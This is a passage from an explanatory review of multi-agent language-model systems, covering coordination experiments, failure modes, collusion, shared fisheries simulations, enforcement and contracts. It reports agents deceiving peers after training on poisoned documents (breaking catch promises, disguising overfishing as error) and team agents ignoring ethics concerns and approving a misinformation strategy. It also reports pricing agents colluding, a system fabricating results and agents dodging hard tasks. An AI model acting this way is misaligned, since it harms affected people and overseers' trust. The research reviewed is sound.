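However, a developer with a new kind of task can't count on the 87%, because the combinations left out of the fitting came from the same benchmarks as the rest. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly.

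Extra agents tended not to help once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This simpler finding passed the strictest statistical checks and held in 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark. The study used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models are much stronger, so a single agent now passes 45% on many more tasks. But the rule comes from experiments with a fixed budget, and developers often use a team because they want to spend more on a job than one agent can use.

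### When agents choose their own work

A team can also be worthwhile because it finishes sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of up to five agents on small coding projects, such as a library of mathematical functions. Each project had 20 subtasks. In one version, 18 were independent. In another, ten formed a chain, each needing the one before. In a third, 16 depended on one another.

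Amdahl's law, a rule from the study of parallel computers, sets a limit on how much time a team can save. If a share p of the work can be done in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The researchers set p at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, so five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned subtasks to the agents in advance. In the second, the agents chose their own subtasks and exchanged messages about who would do what. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 with preassigned work and 0.88 with self-chosen work. If one agent needed an hour for a task, a typical team would need 44 minutes with preassigned work and 68 minutes with self-chosen work.

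Mieczkowski and colleagues attributed the difference to self-organised agents interfering with one another's work. Two agents would edit the same file at once, and one would silently overwrite the other's changes. An agent would rewrite a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or start on a function before the code it relied on existed. The median self-organised run had 19 failed software tests, compared with 4 when the work was preassigned. The self-organised agents also sent more messages, some only to encourage teammates, and spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

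Self-organisation did help with slow teammates, because the other agents could pick up unfinished work instead of waiting. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.4 seconds per round in self-organised teams, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

The experiment is weaker evidence for orchestrators than it may appear. The researchers drew up the assignments themselves, knowing exactly which subtasks depended on which. An orchestrator would have to work out these dependencies, which takes time, and it could get them wrong. The self-organised agents had no fixed procedure for claiming a task. In a contract net, a manager awards each task to a particular bidder, so two agents don't start on the same one by accident. The experiment therefore compared a good plan with peers that had no protocol, and did not test how peers with a protocol would do.

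### Fifteen settings between two extremes

A developer can also mix the two forms. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an adjustable setting that ranges between two systems, MetaAgent and AgentNet. In MetaAgent, a controller plans the work, picks the agents and reviews each result. In AgentNet, whichever agent holds a task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on.

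With the dial at 0, MetaAgent gets the whole question, and with the dial at 1, AgentNet does. At every setting in between, a coordinator first splits the question and then sends each piece at random to one of the two systems. The pieces are small up to 0.5 and larger above it. If d is the setting, the chance that a piece goes to AgentNet is

q = 2d for settings up to 0.5, and q = 2d − 1 above 0.5

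At 0.25 and at 0.75, for instance, each system gets about half of the pieces.

Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings on five sets of questions. The agents carried over experience from earlier practice questions, and the researchers used one set, MMLU-Pro, twice to vary the source of that experience. An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases.

| Questions | MetaAgent only | Best setting in between | AgentNet only | Share of pieces for AgentNet at the best setting in between |
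|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 22% | 89% | 95% | Nearly all |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62% | 67% | 48% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66% | 86% | 84% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 71% | 85% | 64% | Half or almost none (a tie) |
| RBench-T (graduate-level problems) | 56% | 73% | 55% | Almost none |
| SMFR (reasoning) | 24% | 41% | 4% | Almost none |

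The last column shows that a real mixture of the two systems performed best only in AIME and in the second MMLU-Pro case, where it tied with one other setting. At the other winning settings, one system did nearly all the work. Peng and colleagues caution that their results don't show that mixing helps.

Splitting the question beforehand may explain more of the gain. On BBH, accuracy rose from 22% to 75% when the coordinator split the questions, even though MetaAgent still handled almost every piece. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the way the system combines the answers also changes.

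The count of five out of six is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 of the 15 settings lie between the extremes. If all 15 were equally good, an intermediate one would come first 87% of the time by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point lead on RBench-T, but it could easily explain the lead of about 1.5 points in the first MMLU-Pro case. All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the researchers repeated each test only three times, or twice in one case.

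Neither extreme was consistently better. AgentNet was far ahead on BBH but far behind on SMFR. MetaAgent and AgentNet each have their own prompts and procedures, so a different controller or group of peers might have reversed some of these results.

### How teams fail

Success rates don't show what goes wrong inside a team. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 1,642 runs from seven popular frameworks and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes in three categories.

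| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent repeats steps it has already done, or doesn't recognise when the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent ignores a teammate's input, or doesn't ask for information it needs |
| Checking of results | About 24% | The team stops too early, or approves a wrong answer |

Many of the failures in the first category can also happen to a single agent, so better coordination wouldn't necessarily prevent them. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote the agents' roles and added checks in some systems, success rates rose but many failures remained. The systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer models may produce a different mix of failures.

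Some failures are typical of one way of organising a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, peer agents criticised each other's estimates until the one with the correct minority view gave in. In another, agents worked in a fixed sequence, and later agents based a confident forecast on weak evidence from earlier ones without checking it.

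Central control also has a characteristic failure, which Davis and Smith had in mind when they rejected a single controller. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a run with a team of robots in which the central planner misjudged how far the work had got, and all the robots stood idle while an object they needed was still missing. The paper's own method, in which each robot plans for itself and the team confers occasionally, did better overall than the centralised system. But this compared a new method with an existing one, so part of the advantage may come from other improvements.

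### What developers report

Developers' accounts of larger projects support different conclusions. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reports that its orchestrated system did 90.2% better on an internal test than a single agent running on the orchestrator's model. The system also used about 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, as an ordinary chat. Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, so their more modest findings on web research don't contradict this result.

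In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes sixteen agents that worked without an orchestrator to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents shared one code repository, and each claimed a task by adding a small file to a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in usage costs, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

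The approach stopped working for a while when the agents reached the kernel. It was one huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, which left each agent with different files and therefore different bugs. The agents didn't need a central controller once the work had separate parts, but a person had to work out how to separate it.

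*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, first had its agents coordinate as equals. They claimed tasks by locking a shared file, but they held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a more flexible scheme, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor next switched to planners, which explore the code and create tasks, and workers, which each complete one task without coordinating with other workers. The company reported that this solved most of its coordination problems.

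Carlini's and Cursor's agents both claimed tasks from a shared list, with opposite results, but the accounts don't establish why. Carlini's agents had extensive automated tests that showed what was still broken, which may have given them the direction that Cursor's agents lacked. The claiming procedures also differed, and neither developer tried both arrangements on the same project.

### Are these teams multi-agent systems at all?

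Researchers from the older tradition question whether such teams have much to do with multi-agent systems. La Malfa and colleagues object that orchestrators and scripts leave the agents little autonomy. They also point out that developers mostly train language models to answer users, not to negotiate with other agents or work out what those agents want. Some so-called teams just take a majority vote among separate answers. The models also usually take turns or run in lockstep, whereas independent agents would act whenever they had reason to. In a survey of the literature from 2022 to 2025, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting this way.

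In *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, slides for a 2026 panel, Chopra objects that agentic AI is "conceptually single agent". On this view, an orchestrator with five sub-agents is one decision-maker that uses several models.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, takes nearly the opposite view, that these systems are ordinary intelligent agents and multi-agent systems under new names. A planner that creates helpers for subtasks, for example, resembles hierarchies that researchers studied decades ago. He shares La Malfa and colleagues' worry that developers overlook earlier work on negotiation, trust and common standards, and so may have to solve the same problems again.

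The two positions conflict less than they seem to if autonomy is a relation between an agent and someone or something else, as Castelfranchi argued. Botti stresses that agents work without constant human supervision, as a sub-agent does when it runs its own searches for an hour. La Malfa and colleagues look at an agent's relation to other agents, and the same sub-agent has little freedom to refuse the tasks the orchestrator gives it.

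La Malfa and colleagues also give the strongest reply to their objection, that orchestrators and fixed workflows are enough for the complex tasks users want done. For a user with a single job, this reply is largely convincing. A good financial report is no worse because the agents that wrote it couldn't have refused the work. But the objection still affects what one can conclude from the experiments about agents that can refuse.

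### One designer on both sides of the comparison

In all the controlled comparisons above, the researchers wrote the instructions for every agent and gave the whole team one task. No agent had a reason to hide how many resources a task required, protect an owner's interests or leave the work to a teammate. The experiments therefore compare central control with "decentralised" teams that were themselves centrally designed, not with self-determined agents that have their own goals.

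"Decentralised" also means different things in these studies. Agents debate an answer in Kim and colleagues' experiments, choose tasks from a list in Mieczkowski and colleagues', and pass tasks to one another in Peng and colleagues'. The studies therefore don't contradict each other if debating peers do well and peers who choose their own tasks do badly. The teams were also small, with at most nine agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments and five in the other two. That is too few to show whether a controller would become overloaded, as Davis and Smith expected in large networks.

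Researchers could adapt the coding projects to test agents with separate interests. Each of five agents would belong to a different firm, which would pay for the agent's tokens and earn money for each subtask the agent completed. An agent could then turn down an expensive subtask or overstate its cost, and a list of assignments would be only a proposal. The researchers could compare an orchestrator that can only make requests with a contract net that pays the winning bidder. If the orchestrator's requests often failed, the advantage of preassigned work might shrink or disappear, because in the original experiment that advantage depended on every agent doing its assigned work.

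## Does aligning each agent align the group?

The experiments with teams of agents measured whether the work got done. A group can do its work well and still produce a result people object to, as the pricing agents did by earning profits for sellers at customers' expense. A group is aligned to the degree that its joint outcome is what the affected people want, which is separate from whether each agent serves its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

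Under central design, the hope is that a developer can align all the agents working towards a common goal by getting that goal right or by aligning the agent in charge. Among self-determined agents, the hope is that the group as a whole will be acceptable if every agent serves its own principal well.

### The case for one goal

If one firm runs all twelve delivery robots at the depot and gives them the same goal, an inspector has only one goal to read. If the robots keep blocking a fire exit, the firm can correct the goal once and update all twelve, and anyone they harm knows whom to sue. If each robot had a different owner, the inspector would have to read twelve goals, some of them trade secrets, and each owner could blame the others.

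Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that it is easier to give exactly the same goal to AI agents than to people. Two footballers on one team both want to win, but each may also want to score. Agents with identical goals have no reason to deceive one another, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow it.

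These advantages are real, but they require that the agents have the goal the developer thinks they have, that the agents don't all fail at once, and that the goal reaches the agents that do the work.

### One fault in every agent

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. In one set of these documents, most users were out to exploit others. They then had five copies of the model trained on that set fish a simulated lake for up to 12 months, and told each to maximise its own long-term income. The fish stock lasted 1.1 months on average, and none of the 15 runs lasted the year. Five copies without this training sustained the stock all year in all five of their runs.

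Both groups had the same written goal, so an inspector who read only that goal would have found nothing wrong. The fault came from training text about other people's motives. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text, although the fishery runs used models trained on the full set. The firm could still repair every copy with one update, but it would first have to discover the fault, and no copy would stand out from the rest.

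### Copies that check one another

Developers often have several agents check an answer. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For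 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

The vote scored low partly because it counts weak models as heavily as the best one. But the weak models' errors would have lowered the score much less if they had been scattered across different options. Copies of one model presumably share even more errors, and the letter-choosing experiments showed that interaction can produce a group bias that the copies don't have individually.

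### Limits that get lost in delegation

Splitting a correct goal into subtasks can distort it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals and were based on cases in which US agencies had acted against companies, for instance over discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects. The teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

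The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the job, and limits it left out of a subtask tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only projected revenue or searched the web did not. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then dropped the senders from their contacts. In a project to recommend news articles, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it, which it did even though its own ranking method was more balanced.

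Single agents also refused tasks more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. But about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Adding reviewers didn't close the gap either.

The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished for the business proposals and for a software project on hospital treatment, but stayed the same size for the news project. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because single agents also scored low. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, in either direction. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that when all the agents had the same norms in their prompts, changing only the order of their roles changed the outcome substantially.

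### A lake shared by five agents

The lake in Kumar's experiment comes from GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. It is also a good test of the hope that agents who look after their own interests will produce an acceptable whole. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit. If the lake is full and the total catch is H, then

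next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (100 − H))

The lake stays full as long as the total monthly catch, H, is at most 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. At that rate, each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each agent tries to take 12 tons a month instead, the fish run out in the third month, and each ends up with a total of 32 tons.

| Month | Stock (tons) | Total catch | Left in the lake | After doubling |
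|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can nevertheless gain by being the only one to overfish. Suppose one takes 12 tons while the others take 10. The next month starts with 96 tons, and to refill the lake the agents must limit their total catch to 46, or 9.2 each. Over the two months, the overfisher gets 21.2 tons instead of 20, each of the others gets 19.2, and the group loses 2. An agent devoted to its principal therefore has a reason to overfish, unless it expects the others' response to reduce its later catch by more than 1.2 tons.

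In 2024, the best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios. Most of the models never managed it. These results are weaker evidence of selfishness than they seem, because many models emptied the lake in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 tons instead of 120 and so served their own principals badly too.

Piatti and colleagues also found that, without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22%. Survival time rose by four months on average when each agent's memory included a reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

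Newer models do better, but not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight of them in a stricter version of the fishery, where an agent needs 7 units of fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings don't cover this. When the agents could talk but not make binding rules, the lake and at least one agent lasted 12 months in 72.5% of runs. The figure was 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100% for three other models. One of those three, Mistral Large 3, ended with an average of only 1.6 of its five agents still fishing. Across all eight models, the lake lasted and no agent dropped out in 52.5% of runs.

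Knowing how the resource works doesn't seem to be enough to sustain it. Piatti and colleagues found that models which reasoned better about the resource also sustained it longer. But in a similar game with eleven models, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that several answered some kinds of question about the resource almost perfectly and still depleted it sooner than other models did.

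A single exploitative agent can also ruin a group. When Kumar and colleagues put one agent trained on the exploitative documents among four untrained ones, the lake collapsed within the year in all 15 runs, after 3.7 months on average. The trained agent took 23.3 tons in the first month, while each of the others took 10. After promising a limit, it exceeded that limit in its next catch 82% of the time. In one run, it privately planned to take 12 tons because an excess of 2 would look like a mistake. Groups of only untrained agents had sustained the lake, but discussion alone didn't let these four protect it from the fifth.

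### Three failures that good service doesn't prevent

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. Although each model did what a good driver in its own country should do, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

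Agents can also miscoordinate because they are too similar. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of one model collect eight balls without exchanging messages, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness turned off, they never completed the task. Both went for the same ball, collided, and then changed their minds in the same way. Randomness helps only up to a point. If both agents choose among K balls with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different ones is at most

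1 − 1/K

which is 87.5% for eight balls. The same randomness does harm when both agents need to choose the same ball. Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to have each agent work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched its public label, such as "leader". Across their own set of such tasks, this raised the success rate to 99.6%, from 71.1% when the agents tried to predict each other.

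Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. An overfished lake is an example, as is the traffic on Pigou's narrow road. They also imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant serves its user perfectly, but if everyone had one, the restaurants would be half empty despite being fully booked.

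Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want, as when the pricing agents kept prices high. An agent that colludes also fails the seller it works for if that seller wanted it to respect competition law, but not if the seller only wanted profit.

All three failures can therefore occur even when every agent is aligned with its principal. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome other people want.

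### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach a similar conclusion by examining agents' capabilities rather than their goals. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach one alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, the third of which requires the other two. At the depot, for example, one agent might be able to look up customers' addresses and another the dates on which customers have suspended deliveries. Neither could produce a list of empty houses alone, but together they could.

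*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents that are safe on every input can form an unsafe system once they exchange messages. A safety check would have to cover the whole system, which the paper treats as one bigger agent. A firm that owns both agents could at least attempt such a check, but rival firms would first have to let someone see both agents.

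These proofs show that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, but they don't show that this usually happens. Such agents can also form a safe group if the designer plans for how they will act together. *VACS* (2026) gives each agent a filter that corrects its unsafe actions, and designs each filter on the assumption that the other agents obey theirs. Under certain conditions, the separate filters keep the whole group consistent. The depot's token rule works the same way, because a robot that waits for the token is safe only if the other robot waits for it too.

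A group can also be more reliable than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which the agents that write and the agents that check have access to different information. When given an impossible research task, the system first tried to fabricate results, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. This is one case, so it shows only that a suitable structure can sometimes compensate for unreliable agents.

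The experiments' relevance to aligned agents is open to dispute. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) agrees that aligning each agent doesn't guarantee an aligned group, but points out that the studies define alignment differently and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Shen's single agents, for instance, scored well below the maximum for ethics. One could argue that better agents would have formed better teams, and the results for Opus 4.5 partly support this. The argument is weaker for conflict and collusion, where the trouble comes from what the principals want.

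### Training agents to care about the group

An obvious answer is to train agents to care about other people as well as their principals. An assistant that cared somewhat about other diners would book only one table. According to Hammond and colleagues, simple learning agents with a built-in dislike of inequality cooperate better in games like the fishery.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on documents in which most users wanted to help others. Placing one such agent among four untrained ones did no obvious harm, as 14 of 15 lakes lasted the year. But groups of five trained agents succeeded in only 6 of 15 runs, while the untrained model succeeded in all of its runs. The documents described helpful people but didn't explain how to share a lake, so this is a weak test of training for cooperation. Still, it suggests that kinder agents don't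 automatically manage a resource better.

An agent's concern for the group can also be easy to change. Rehm had agents vote on a rule that would permanently remove one of them from a lake that could no longer feed all five. Agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. This rose to 91% with an added sentence about their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% with one about acting in their own interest. An owner who writes an agent's instructions could therefore undo much of what its developer intended.

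Owners may well want agents that put them ahead of strangers. A user whose assistant leaves restaurant tables free for other people will sometimes fail to get one, and may switch to a less considerate product.

It is harder to decide whose idea of the group's good the agents should adopt. Mistral Large 3 always saved the lake but lost most of the people who fished it, and someone who cares about fish stocks would judge that differently from someone who cares about the fishers. Who counts as part of the group matters just as much, because pricing agents that cared about "the group" and took it to mean the sellers would collude more. Shen and colleagues measured ethics mainly by Anthropic's published constitution and also graded the GPT models by OpenAI's. They leave it to experts in ethics and law to decide what ethical behaviour in such teams should be.

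A developer could align the group by training every agent it sells to protect the same third parties. The developer would then set some of the goals of agents working for rival firms, and a mistake in its view of the common good would affect all of those agents.

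## What can steer a group that nobody commands?

A developer can retrain only the agents it makes. When a group's agents serve different principals, anyone who wants to change how the group behaves has to change the agents' environment, such as the actions they can take, the payments they receive for those actions, and what they can find out about one another.

### Blocking moves or punishing them

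An auction house can reject a late bid and ban a winner who doesn't pay, even though it can't read bidders' minds. Electronic institutions apply this approach to software agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces them to work from around 2001. The designer of an institution defines roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and scenes, such as registration and bidding. For each scene, the designer lists the messages each role may send and the steps that lead to the next scene. These rules don't depend on how an agent works inside, so agents from rival firms can all take part.

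Software can enforce some rules by making a breach impossible, as the program that controls the depot's bay door does. It can't do this for a rule against collusion, because each price or quantity that a colluding firm chooses may be permissible in itself. For such a rule, the institution has to let agents act and penalise breaches afterwards. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) divides this work into identifying a violation, choosing a sanction and applying it. Identifying violations is often the bottleneck, because an institution sees only part of what agents do.

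### Rules in a prompt and rules with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested written rules and enforced rules in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made two products and couldn't exchange messages. They could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm making only one product.

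Suppose each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the two firms' cheaper products are different. Each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it sold. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

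The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules, and in the second, a notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. The third used a published "governance graph", which listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the events that moved it between them. The graph included routes back to good standing. One program used fixed thresholds to look for signs of collusion in the public market data, and a second applied only the penalties in the graph. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Each firm saw its own status and its rival's every round, but the programs never changed the quantities the firms chose.

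The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each competed against a copy of itself and against each of the others, for 90 runs per regime.

| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

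The enforced graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The notice had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

The researchers explain the difference with a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is about $356. If half of all collusion leads to a penalty, the penalty has to cost at least $712. A 35% fine on $1,800 is only $630, which is too low, but a 75% fine is $1,350, which is enough.

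But fines may not explain the whole effect, because firms under the enforced regime also received updates every round on their standing and how to recover, while the notice never changed. The three-way comparison doesn't separate the effect of this extra information from that of the penalties. The firms also didn't simply learn to comply, since 81 of the 90 enforced runs involved at least one warning or penalty, and the program imposed 427 fines in total.

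Critics of fixed thresholds expect agents to learn to stay just inside them, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Under their graph, firms could get relief from penalties only if an index of market concentration was 0.65 or lower. In a two-firm market, one firm could have 77% of a product's sales without exceeding that limit, more than the 64% in the equilibrium above. The study also measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, the same things the program penalised, so a firm that found another way to keep prices high could have scored well. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop was the fines, so the figure doesn't show how much customers gained.

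### Contracts that make cooperation pay

Agents can also change their own incentives by agreeing to pay one another. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Under the paper's contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5. X's payoff is listed first.

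| | Without a contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| X cooperates, Y defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| X defects, Y cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

If Y cooperates, X now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If Y defects, X gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. X therefore does better by cooperating in both cases, and any payment above 1 would have this effect. Selfish players have a reason to sign, because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

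Christoffersen and colleagues study games in which all agents see the full state, and one agent proposes a contract that any other can veto. They prove that if the available contracts are varied enough, the group earns its highest possible total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats.

The researchers also trained agents by reinforcement learning in five simulated games, with two, four or eight agents. In one game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by only 1, so the ambulance can pay the cars to let it through and still gain. In another, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and agents can pay whoever does the cleaning. In almost every case, agents with contracts earned much more in total than agents that each learned selfishly. They often matched or beat a single controller trained to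 maximise the total, probably because a controller must search every combination of the agents' actions. However, standard training worked poorly in the river game with four or eight agents, so the researchers had to let the agents practise under random contracts before any agent proposed one.

In the theory, the proposer keeps the whole gain, and the others end up no better off than if they had refused. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can make proposals. Agents in the model can't break a contract, because the payments change their rewards automatically. Real firms would need something outside the agents to detect a breach and collect the money.

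Language models can draft such contracts themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In the contract version, the agents proposed contracts and voted on them, and each then decided whether to accept the winning contract. In the mediation version, agents could hand their decision to a third party whose plan they knew in advance. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the agents from universal defection (0%) towards universal cooperation (100%).

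| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| Binding contract | 80% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners whose past behaviour is visible | 23–32% |
| None | 7% |

The averages include weak players such as GPT-4o. When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned more, the first three arrangements all reached at least 99%.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could help agents collude. Pricing programs are slow to learn to punish a rival that undercuts them, but two sellers with a binding contract could agree on the penalty before the first sale. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, but payment software would carry one out unless somebody had programmed it not to.

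### What an agent must know before it can refuse

An agent without a contract can still protect itself by declining to deal with an unreliable partner. Burgess recommends this in his downstream principle, but the agent needs to know how the partner has behaved, whether the record of that behavior is genuine, and whether the partner is still the same party.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to supply such information. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Certification would verify claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would identify one running instance, since two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, and would collect that instance's certificates. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and release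 it only for legal action, so the name needn't be public.

IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and someone may be able to strip identifying data from what an agent sends. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

Records need a lasting identity because an agent that can cheaply start again has less to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between honest work and cheating once under a name that the agent then abandons. In simplified form, cheating pays if

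G + V₀ − κ > V

A courier agent gains by stealing its load only if the load's value, G, is more than V − V₀ + κ, where V is the value of future business with its present record, V₀ is the value of future business after a restart, and κ is the cost of restarting. If V is £9,000, V₀ is £4,000 and κ is £50, the load must be worth more than £5,050. A better record makes honesty more valuable, but it also attracts bigger loads, which increase the temptation to steal.

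A stake, which is a deposit the agent loses if it cheats, can make honesty the better choice. For a £10,000 load, the stake would have to exceed £4,950. Gatta and colleagues note that stakes also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

Open ratings can go badly wrong, as they did in ERC-8004, a public registry of agents that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to two others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry held more than 170,000 agent identities and 150,000 ratings by 13 May. Anyone except an agent's own owner or operator could rate it, without proof of having used it. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, had accounts that traced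 back to a shared original funder, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it in each case.

Xiong and colleagues also calculated what it takes to change a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings of 100 needed to lift the average to a target τ is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

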